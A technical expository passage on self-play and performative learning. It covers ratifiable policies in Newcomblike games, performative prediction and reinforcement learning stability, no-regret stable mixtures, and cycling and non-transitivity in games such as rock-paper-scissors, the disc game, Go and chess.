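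Like the partial rule, these learners still treat the other players as part of the environment. The rule ignores how the opponent's weights will change after an update, but it accounts for everything the opponent does within a game. An ordinary learner can therefore detect some of the consequences of defection when its opponent adapts during the game. The two failed variants are consistent with this explanation, since their learners had little reason to learn to adapt in this way.

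### Ratifiable policies

An environment can respond to a learner's policy even if it contains no copy of the learner. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an interviewer does this by reading source code. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more everyday example, in which other drivers cut in front of self-driving cars once they know the cars are always cautious.

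The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an agent can take a closed box or take both the closed box and an open one that contains a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version the small prize is 5, the large prize is 10, and the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action it will draw. If the agent takes one box with probability x, the closed box contains the 10 with probability x. The expected rewards are then:

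- One box: 10x
- Both boxes: 5 + 10x
- The policy as a whole: 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A value-based learner estimates the return of each action and favours the highest, so it moves towards taking both boxes. As it does, the closed box is full less often, and the learner ends up earning 5.

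Bell and colleagues use the term "ratifiable", from decision theory, to describe the policies such learners can settle on. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes is among the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. They prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the actions with the highest estimates, any policy it converges to is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

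In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy π, π is ratifiable exactly when (π, π) is a Nash equilibrium. Defection is therefore the only ratifiable policy in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Other games can have several ratifiable policies, some with higher payoffs than others. If two players earn 2 each when both choose a, 1 each when both choose b, and nothing otherwise, a learner could settle on always choosing a, always choosing b, or choosing a with probability 1/3.

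A learner may also fail to settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues had learners play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the learner's own policy, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always choosing rock would draw every game and earn 0, but this policy is not ratifiable because paper would beat rock. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three moves equally often, which earns −3 on average. In the experiments, the learners settled on neither policy and kept switching between moves. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners can never converge in this game.

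The theorems cover value-based learners but leave the question open for policy-gradient methods. For small games like these, the partial rule provides part of the answer. If the learner adjusts its action probabilities directly, its payoff against a fixed copy is a linear function of those probabilities. The partial rule can then settle only where no other policy does better against the current copy, which is again a Nash equilibrium. This is not guaranteed for a neural network, which may stop at a policy that small changes to its weights cannot improve but larger changes might.

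Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies rather than single actions. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a set of hypotheses about the world, including some in which the environment depends on its policy, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but the implementation so far handles only decisions in which the state never changes, which excludes games such as chess.

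## Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict. Their theory covers any model that changes the data it is later retrained on. Self-play fits this description because each version of the learner changes the games the next version learns from.

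### Stable and optimal models

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. The map itself never changes, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

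PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

The weights appear twice, as they do in u(θ, θ), the payoff of a policy against its own copy. A second function separates the two roles:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ′)

This is the average loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ produces. It gives two ways for a model to be the best:

- θ is performatively stable if no θ′ makes DPR(θ, θ′) lower than DPR(θ, θ). No other model does better on the data that θ produces, so retraining on these data has no reason to change it.
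- θ is performatively optimal if no θ′ makes DPR(θ′, θ′) lower than DPR(θ, θ). Here each candidate faces the data that it would produce itself.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.6 + 0.2θ. The stable model, with θ = 0.125, forecasts 62.5%, and the coin lands heads 62.5% of the time. The optimal model, with θ = 0.167, forecasts 66.7%, although the true probability is 63.3%. Its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.2344 to 0.2333. The gap can be much larger, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defection is stable and cooperation is optimal.

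### When retraining converges

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. In its simplest form, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation, each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)} ℓ(z; θ)

For the coin, this gives θₜ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.2θₜ. Starting from 0, the next weights are 0.1, 0.12, 0.124 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.125.

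Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining always converges. It uses three constants:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data.** If the weights of two models are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most εr apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other by shifting probability.
- **β, the smoothness of the loss.** This limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the weights change.
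- **γ, the curvature of the loss.** This is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the weights change. The lowest point of a strongly curved loss moves little when the data shift. (This γ is not the discount factor.)

If two models are a distance r apart, retraining each on its own data produces models at most (εβ/γ)r apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the model closer to a single stable point. If the ratio is ½, for example, ten rounds reduce the distance to that point by a factor of at least 1,000.

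Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. The curvature condition is particularly important for games. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and the data point is y = εθ. For a fixed y, the loss is linear in θ, so it is lowest at one end of the range. Retraining therefore jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the payoff against a fixed opponent is also linear in the player's probabilities, so the curvature is zero and the theorem does not guarantee that retraining converges.

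The condition covers the worst case, and retraining may converge without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten recorded features to look less likely to default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people altered their features slightly and diverged when they altered them a lot. A variant that took one gradient step per round also converged for small alterations, although none of the tested settings met its theoretical condition.

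Retraining can converge to a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how quickly the loss changes with the data, so they are close when ε is small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case with εβ/γ between ½ and 1 in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

A simple example has the same property. Let the loss be ½θ² − θz, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the data point be z = 0.8θ. The best model for a data point z is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 and the model converges to 0. But the performative risk is ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at 0, so the model retraining converges to is the worst one.

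### An example with no stable model

If the data change abruptly in response to the model, there may be no stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, with squared loss (z − θ)². The data point z is 0 if θ exceeds ½ and 1 otherwise, so the outcome never matches the prediction.

The table compares retraining on the latest data point with retraining on all data so far, both starting from θ = 0. For squared loss, the best model for several data points is their average.

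| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, latest data only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model, all data so far | 0 | 1 | ½ | ⅔ | ½ | ⅗ |
| Data point that either model produces | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both methods produce the same data. The first alternates forever and has a loss of 1 in every round, the highest possible. The second settles near ½, and its loss approaches ¼. Since ¼ is also the lowest possible performative risk, ½ is performatively optimal. But it is not stable, because if the developers deployed ½ in every round, the data point would always be 1, and retraining would move the model to 1.

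Abrupt changes like this are common in practice, because many decisions depend on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold receive extra help. Pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

### Why a stable model can be hard to find

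If the data change smoothly, the loss is convex and the weights stay within a bounded range, at least one stable model exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, including for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the weights. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, is equally hard.

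The proof disguises an arbitrary fixed-point problem as retraining. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Take the loss ½‖θ‖² − θ·z and let the data be z = g(θ). One round of retraining then turns θ into g(θ), so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of g. Now take any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

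This function has the same fixed points as T. If λ is small, g barely moves θ, and its sensitivity is barely above 1. A small λ also makes every model look almost stable, so an approximate answer has to be more precise to be useful. The point at which the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the accuracy required. For any accuracy, an efficient algorithm exists if εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a small enough amount.

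Anagnostides and colleagues also show that if an algorithm learns about the data only by retraining, the number of rounds it needs may grow exponentially with the number of weights. Developers could lower εβ/γ by adding a penalty that makes the loss more curved, but this may eliminate the stable models they wanted to find.

### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner choose at random among several models. A mixture μ is a probability distribution over models. To deploy it, one draws a model from μ, and the data then depend on the model drawn. The mixture is stable to within δ if

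E_{θ∼μ} DPR(θ, θ) ≤ min_θ′ E_{θ∼μ} DPR(θ, θ′) + δ

In other words, no single model would have had an average loss more than δ lower on the data that the mixture produced.

Their theorem shows how to obtain such a mixture from a no-regret algorithm. In each round t, the algorithm chooses a model θₜ and then learns the loss function ℓₜ for that round. Its regret after T rounds is how much worse it did than the best fixed model in hindsight:

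Regret_T = Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σₜ ℓₜ(θ)

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that Regret_T / T approaches zero, even if an adversary picks each loss function after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo draw each data point zₜ from D(θₜ) and set ℓₜ(θ) = ℓ(zₜ; θ). They prove that the uniform mixture over θ₁, …, θ_T is then stable to within Regret_T / T, on average over the random data. For bounded losses, this holds for every distribution map, including discontinuous ones.

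The proof has three steps:

1. Pick any rival model θ′. The quantity to bound is the expected loss of θₜ minus that of θ′, both on data from D(θₜ), averaged over all rounds.
2. In each round, replace this expected difference with the difference on the actual data point zₜ. The algorithm chooses θₜ before zₜ is known, so the error from this replacement is zero on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
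3. What remains is the algorithm's average regret compared with θ′, which is at most Regret_T / T.

The algorithm's guarantee requires no special properties of the distribution map because it holds even when an adversary chooses the data. A population that reacts to the model can do no more harm than that adversary.

In the example above, retraining on the latest data has a loss of 1 per round, while the fixed model ½ would have had a loss of ¼. The average regret therefore stays at ¾ per round, so an equal mixture of 0 and 1 is not stable. Retraining on all data so far is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly curved, and its average regret after T rounds falls roughly as log T / T. Gradient descent works for any convex loss, but the bound on its average regret falls more slowly, as 1/√T. If the size of the gradients and the range of the weights are both at most 1, 10,000 rounds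 give a mixture that is stable to within 0.015.

The theorem applies to the whole mixture, not just the last model, so the learner has to keep many models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a follow-up by the same authors, reduces the number of deployments. Averaging the weights into one model is no substitute, because earlier guarantees for the average apply only when εβ/γ is below 1. Stability also still compares the mixture with a rival model in hindsight, on data that the rival did not produce, so a stable mixture may have a high performative risk. Farina and Perdomo leave open which distribution maps make stable solutions also optimal.

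### Policies that change their environment

A reinforcement learner influences its data even in a fixed environment, because its actions determine which states it visits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies a stronger effect, in which the policy changes the environment's rules. Deploying a policy π creates an environment M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities. For example, a recommender system may change how its users behave.

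Let V(π′; M(π)) be the expected return of policy π′ in M(π), the environment that policy π creates. A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher expected return in M(π). It is performatively optimal if no other policy π′ has a higher expected return in its own environment, M(π′), than π has in M(π).

Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ and the response strength is 0.2, action a gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and action b gives 0.5 + 0.2θ. Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. Choosing a with probability 0.25 gives the maximum average, 0.525. But at that point b gives 0.55 and a only 0.45, so a learner that treats these rewards as fixed switches to b completely, and its average reward falls back to 0.5.

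To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues work with occupancy measures instead of policies. An occupancy measure d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is linear in d, so it lacks the curvature that retraining needs. They therefore subtract a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖². Reinforcement learning also brings a complication that prediction does not have: when the transition probabilities change, so does the set of occupancy measures that any policy could achieve. They prove that retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

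λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transitions depend on the policy, and γ is the discount factor.

This condition is very demanding. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ has to be about 197,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so the penalty would far outweigh the reward. The theorem shows that enough regularisation stabilises retraining, but it is a poor guide to how much a real system needs. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list, and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies.

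Real environments may also take time to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) considers environments that adjust only partly after each deployment. Retraining immediately then uses data from an environment that is still changing. One remedy is to delay retraining until the environment has had time to adjust. Mixed delayed retraining also uses data from several deployments and converges faster.

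All these methods look for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first efficient method for finding optimal ones. The method changes the policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, deploys both versions, and measures the return of each in the environment it creates. The difference between the returns includes the effect of the environment's response, so the method doesn't need a model of that response. It averages many of these measurements and moves the policy in the direction estimated to raise the return most.

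Chen and Huang prove that a policy is optimal if no small change can improve it, provided three conditions hold. The environment must respond smoothly to changes in the policy, every state must receive a minimum share of visits, and the bonus for random behaviour must be strong relative to the environment's response. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. This is feasible in a simulator, but it would be expensive if each evaluation meant releasing a new recommender system.

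### Local and global stability

Farina and Perdomo's theorem does not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. It needs a no-regret algorithm, and low regret is hard to achieve when the transition probabilities change from round to round. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguishes two kinds of stable mixture:

- **Global stability** means that no single rival policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture creates.
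- **Local stability** uses the same comparison, but it weights the gain from better actions in each state by how often the deployed policy visits that state, not by how often the rival would. For a single policy, this means that no small change is an improvement.

Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly the environment responds to the policy. The algorithm, a version of Hedge, raises the probability of actions with high estimated returns, with larger changes in states the policy visits often. The remaining gap to local stability shrinks as 1/√T.

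Global stability may be impossible, even for mixtures. Mandal shows this with a "survival chain", a construction that the paper credits to the AI model Fable 5. The agent has to pass through a series of stages and is rewarded only after the last one. At each stage it chooses between two actions. One is safe, and the other ends the episode without reward some of the time, for example half the time. The same action is safe at every stage, and it is whichever one gives the deployed policy the lower chance of survival.

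Suppose there are four stages. A policy that tosses a coin at each stage survives with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, and no policy does better in the environment it creates. Now take a mixture of two policies that are almost coin tosses, one slightly more likely to choose action 1 and the other slightly more likely to choose action 2. Each action is then safe in half the episodes. A rival policy that chooses action 1 at a single stage passes that stage with probability ½(1 + ½) = 0.75, no better than a coin toss. The local gap can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero.

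A rival that chooses action 1 at every stage does much better. It survives for certain in half of the episodes and with probability 0.5⁴ in the other half, for an average of 0.53. Changing the proportions of the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because either "always 1" or "always 2" will still survive at least 53% of the time. The rival gains by being right at all four stages in the same episode, which a test of one stage at a time cannot detect.

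The problem is smaller if the transition probabilities for every state and action always stay within a total distance ε_P of some reference values. Mandal proves that another version of Hedge then reaches global stability up to an error floor of γε_P / (1 − γ)³, which remains however long training continues. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this floor is 9, while the highest possible return is 10.

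The true limit may be much lower. Mandal proves that some learners cannot get below γε_P / (8(1 − γ)), which is about 0.011 in the same case. This lower bound applies only to learners that have seen a limited number of episodes, so it does not show that the error would persist with unlimited data. A two-stage survival chain gives a lower bound without this restriction, but that bound shrinks with the square of ε_P.

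### Self-play in these terms

To describe self-play in this framework, let M(π) be a symmetric two-player game in which a copy of π plays the other side. Deploying a new policy changes the environment by replacing the opponent with a copy of that policy. The return V(π′; M(π)) is u(π′, π), the payoff of π′ against π.

| Performative learning | Self-play |
|---|---|
| Deployed model or policy | Current version of the learner |
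| Data or environment that it produces | Games against its copy |
| Performatively stable policy | Policy that is a best response to itself |
| Performatively optimal policy | Policy with the highest payoff against its own copy |
| Retraining on the latest data | Finding a best response to the latest version |
| Retraining on all data so far | Finding a best response to all past versions together |
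| Stable mixture | Pool of past versions, one of which plays each game |

Anagnostides and colleagues match stable models with Nash equilibria and optimal models with Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy first and anticipates the other's response. Mandal gives opponents that adapt to the learner as a reason to study performative reinforcement learning, and in experiments by Mandal and colleagues, a second agent provided the environment's response. Farina and Perdomo point out that no-regret learning is closely related to Nash equilibria in zero-sum games. The application to copies of the learner and the comparison between stable mixtures and pools of past versions are inferences from these results.

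In symmetric zero-sum games, the comparison with a pool is exact. Every policy scores zero against its own copy, so a mixture μ is stable to within δ if and only if

E_{π∼μ} u(π′, π) ≤ δ for every policy π′

The left-hand side is a rival's average payoff against an opponent drawn from the mixture, and its maximum over all rivals is the mixture's exploitability. A stable mixture in such a game is therefore a pool that no rival can exploit by more than δ. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" in equal numbers form such a pool with δ = 0, although each alone is easy to beat.

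Farina and Perdomo's theorem then shows that if a no-regret learner trains against its latest copy, the pool of its past versions has exploitability of at most Regret_T / T. The learner can treat the copy as fixed in every round, as the partial rule does. Retraining on all data so far corresponds to fictitious play, a much older procedure from game theory.

The correspondence has limits even in zero-sum games. The standard regret guarantees require a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The theorem explains why a pool of weak members can be strong, but it does not guarantee that a pool of networks will be strong.

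The problem of local stability also arises in games with several moves. Mandal describes a two-player survival chain in which an opponent decides which action is safe. If the opponent makes the same choice at every stage, a player who tosses coins can be locally stable and still do worse than a rival who always picks one action. Unlike the original chain, this one has a globally stable solution, in which both players toss a coin at every stage. But a learner that tests only for local stability may not find it.

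A pool can also change what the theorem implies if the learner trains against it. Suppose the developers replace a tenth of the opponents with copies of the latest version after each round. The mix of opponents then follows

Dₜ = 0.9 Dₜ₋₁ + 0.1 D(θₜ)

Farina and Perdomo discuss this kind of gradual response, which Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced for populations that react to a series of models. A no-regret learner still does nearly as well as the best fixed policy against the opponents it met. But it may now score above zero by beating old versions of itself, and the best fixed policy may score even higher, so low regret no longer implies low exploitability.

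Outside zero-sum games, stability guarantees much less. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. A pool contains "always left" and "always right" in equal numbers. Each policy earns 1 with its own copy, while any rival would earn ½ on average against the pool, so the mixture is stable. But if two drivers draw policies from the pool separately, they choose different sides half the time. They always choose the same side only if they share the same random draw, an arrangement game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium.

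Performative optimality is useful in exactly the games where stability is weak. For the two drivers, it selects a policy that always keeps to one side. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy is optimal, so Chen and Huang's method without its bonus for randomness would learn nothing, like the total rule.

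## Why self-play can go in circles

If a rock-paper-scissors player always switches to the best response to its own latest version, it plays rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, yet the player ends up back where it started. But self-play made chess and Go programs much stronger, so games must differ in how much cycling they allow.

### A ranking plus rock-paper-scissors

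Balduzzi and colleagues define two extreme kinds of game. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating f, and its payoff is the difference between its own rating and its opponent's. In a cyclic game, every agent's payoff averages zero over all opponents, so its wins against some are balanced by losses to others. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one:

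φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + ψ(v, w)

One part of the payoff φ(v, w) is f(v) − f(w), where the rating f(v) is v's average payoff against all agents, itself included. The other part, ψ(v, w), is the remainder. Ratings average zero over all agents because one agent's gain is another's loss, so the average of f(v) − f(w) over all opponents w is f(v). The average of φ(v, w) over w is also f(v), by definition. The remainder ψ therefore averages zero for every agent, which makes it cyclic.

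For example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If the payoff is the probability of winning minus ½, the ratings are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

| Match | Payoff to the first agent | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C against A | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

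The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 0.3.

Self-play trains each version to beat the last one, as if ratings alone decided who wins. In a transitive game, a version that beats the last one has a higher rating, so it also beats all earlier ones. In the example, a learner that moves from C to B to A improves both times. But only C beats A, so the next step takes the learner back to the lowest rating of the three.

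A remainder does not always mean there is a loop. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Elo model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. These agents have a clear order, but the same calculation leaves a remainder of about 0.1, because rating differences can add up without limit while probabilities cannot exceed 100%. The remainder disappears if the payoffs are the logarithms of the odds instead.

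### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues' disc game shows how a learner that takes small gradient steps can cycle. Each agent is a point in a disc, v = (v₁, v₂), and the payoff is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Agent v beats agent w if v lies less than half a turn clockwise from w. Three agents spaced evenly around the centre therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. An agent at the centre draws with every other agent and is the Nash equilibrium.

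Let the disc have a radius of 0.7, so that no payoff exceeds 0.49 and each can stand for a probability of winning minus ½. The learner starts at a distance of 0.5 from the centre. Against a fixed copy of itself, its payoff rises fastest in the direction (v₂, −v₁), which is at right angles to its own position. A step of size 0.1 gives

v′ = v + 0.1 × (v₂, −v₁)

The new version's payoff against the old one is 0.1 × (v₁² + v₂²). This is always positive, so every version beats its predecessor. But each step turns the policy by about 5.7 degrees and moves it about 0.5% further from the centre.

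| Version | Degrees turned | Wins against the previous version | Wins against the starting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 16 | 91 | 52.9% | 77.1% |
| 31 | 177 | 53.4% | 51.5% |
| 32 | 183 | 53.4% | 48.6% |
| 47 | 268 | 54.0% | 18.4% |
| 63 | 360 | 54.6% | 49.9% |

From version 32 the learner loses to the version it started from, and by version 63 it has completed almost exactly one full circle. It reaches the edge of the disc at step 68. If the algorithm moves the learner back to the edge whenever a step would take it outside, the learner circles forever.

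The learner also becomes more exploitable as each step takes it further from the one policy that nobody can beat. A best-responding opponent beats the starting version 85% of the time and a version on the edge 99% of the time.

Elo ratings may not reveal that a learner is going in circles. If only successive versions play each other, the learner gains about 1,500 Elo points the first time it goes around the cycle, even though it returns to where it started. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when a game is not transitive, estimated Elo ratings depend on who plays whom.

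### The latest policy and the average

Smaller steps reduce the outward drift but don't stop the circling. In the disc game, the distance from the centre grows by 37% per lap with a step size of 0.1 and by 3% with a step size of 0.01. In continuous time, where the steps become infinitely small, the path is a closed circle.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses a large family of no-regret algorithms in continuous time. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the mixture of actions that maximises the expected total minus a penalty, which is usually smaller for more random mixtures. The player's average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. But in two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the players' strategies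 keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began, for almost every starting point.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why self-play can go in circles. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and faces a copy of itself. Under multiplicative weights, a common self-play algorithm, each probability grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to that move's payoff, which is s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors. These rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. At the equilibrium, where each probability is ⅓, the product is 1/27, its highest possible value. A player that starts with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼ has a product of 1/32, so it can never reach the equilibrium. Its probabilities circle the equilibrium instead, and none of them ever falls to zero, because that would make the product zero.

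The player's average strategy over time does reach the equilibrium. After a full lap, r is back where it started, so its growth rate, s − p, must have averaged zero. The other two growth rates also average zero, so r, p and s each average 1/3. So a pool of all versions from one lap can't be exploited, even though each version in it can be. This agrees with Farina and Perdomo's theorem about pools of past versions.

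The general proof also relies on a constant quantity, which keeps the differences between the running totals bounded. The learning process preserves volume in the space of these differences, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. A theorem by Henri Poincaré then implies that almost every path returns close to its start. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends such results to a large class of games whose payoffs are not convex or concave.

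If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. Each player can settle on one policy only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomness.

The average of all past policies can be much harder to beat than the latest one. In the disc game, for any single version on the edge, some opponent can win 99% of the time. But after 1,000 steps along the edge, no opponent can win more than 51% of its games against a version drawn at random from all 1,000. The payoff in this game is linear in the weights, so one can also average the weights into a single policy, unlike with neural networks.

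Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train against a pool. They used two games: Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and whoever wins more areas wins, and differentiable Lotto, a related game with smooth payoffs. The final agent from self-play did worst in both. They then compared all the agents that self-play had produced as a population. Self-play still came last in Lotto, but by less, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods.

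### The spinning-top hypothesis

Few games that people play are as cyclic as the disc game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among policies of that skill. The shape is narrow at the top because there are few ways to play extremely well, and narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. In between, many styles of play beat some rivals and lose to others.

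The middle can be enormously wide. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. They prove that for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ players, rounded down to a whole number, the game has a set of policies that produces exactly those results. The construction is simple:

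1. Give each policy a number.
2. Have each policy use its opening moves to send its number in code.
3. Once both policies know whom they face, have them look up the result in the table and play so as to bring it about, even if one has to lose on purpose.

If the table describes one long loop, the policies form the same loop. Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, which is enough for any table of 47 players. In Go, each player can place stones on its own half of the board, and the order of 180 placements can encode more than 1,000 bits. Both results remain possible because a player can always resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies.

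This proves that huge cycles exist, but not that training gets caught in them. Policies that spend the opening exchanging numbers and then sometimes lose deliberately are weak, and Czarnecki and colleagues consider humans unlikely to play this way. For tic-tac-toe, they also calculated that the bound falls rapidly as the policies search deeper, because a player that looks further ahead has fewer moves to spare for sending messages.

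Czarnecki and colleagues then looked for the shape in nine games:

- tic-tac-toe and a version in which completing a line loses
- Connect Four
- Hex on a 3×3 board
- Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- StarCraft II

The agents for the eight board games, about 1,000 per game, came from search programs run at different depths and with different random seeds. Some of these agents tried to lose. The StarCraft II agents were the 900 from AlphaStar's league.

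To measure the width, they grouped the agents into "Nash clusters". The first cluster contains every agent used in an equilibrium of the full table of results. They removed these agents, found an equilibrium among the rest to form the second cluster, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves form one cluster, while in a perfectly transitive game each agent has its own cluster. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium skill and smaller towards both ends. But in Blotto they kept growing with skill, because an unexploitable player has to choose with equal probability among all the ways of rearranging its coins across the areas.

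In simulated training on these tables, a population started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but populations above a certain size, which varied by game, almost always reached the strongest agent. The exception was the disc game, where populations of every size kept cycling.

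The samples are a weak point because tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ policies that behave differently, and nothing guarantees that 1,000 search programs represent them evenly. Czarnecki and colleagues also caution that the StarCraft result describes AlphaStar's league rather than StarCraft itself. The league's early agents look as if they were designed to lose, because later agents trained to beat them and the early agents never trained to defend themselves.

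### Cycles in human games

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion game records from the chess sites Lichess and FICS and built tables of results from samples of them. Both the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way loops peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and fell on either side. They suggest that many players may get stuck in this range because improving requires learning to beat many different styles.

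But the "players" in these tables are ranges of ratings, so in a loop, for example, one range beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. If a pair of ranges had no games, the researchers filled the gap with the result that Elo ratings predict, and these predictions never form loops. Gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so filling them this way may make the ends look narrower.

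In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied this method to more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) and found a similar shape. They also report a three-way cycle among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pair. The cycle depends on all three results, but the standard error for 100 games is about five percentage points, so the 54% could easily be chance.

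Small samples can produce many false loops. If three players are equally strong and each pair plays one decisive game, they form a loop a quarter of the time. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) had language models play each other at five board games and found many loops in every game except chess. Some loops included nearly all the models. The results come from three round-robins, so at least some of these loops may be noise.

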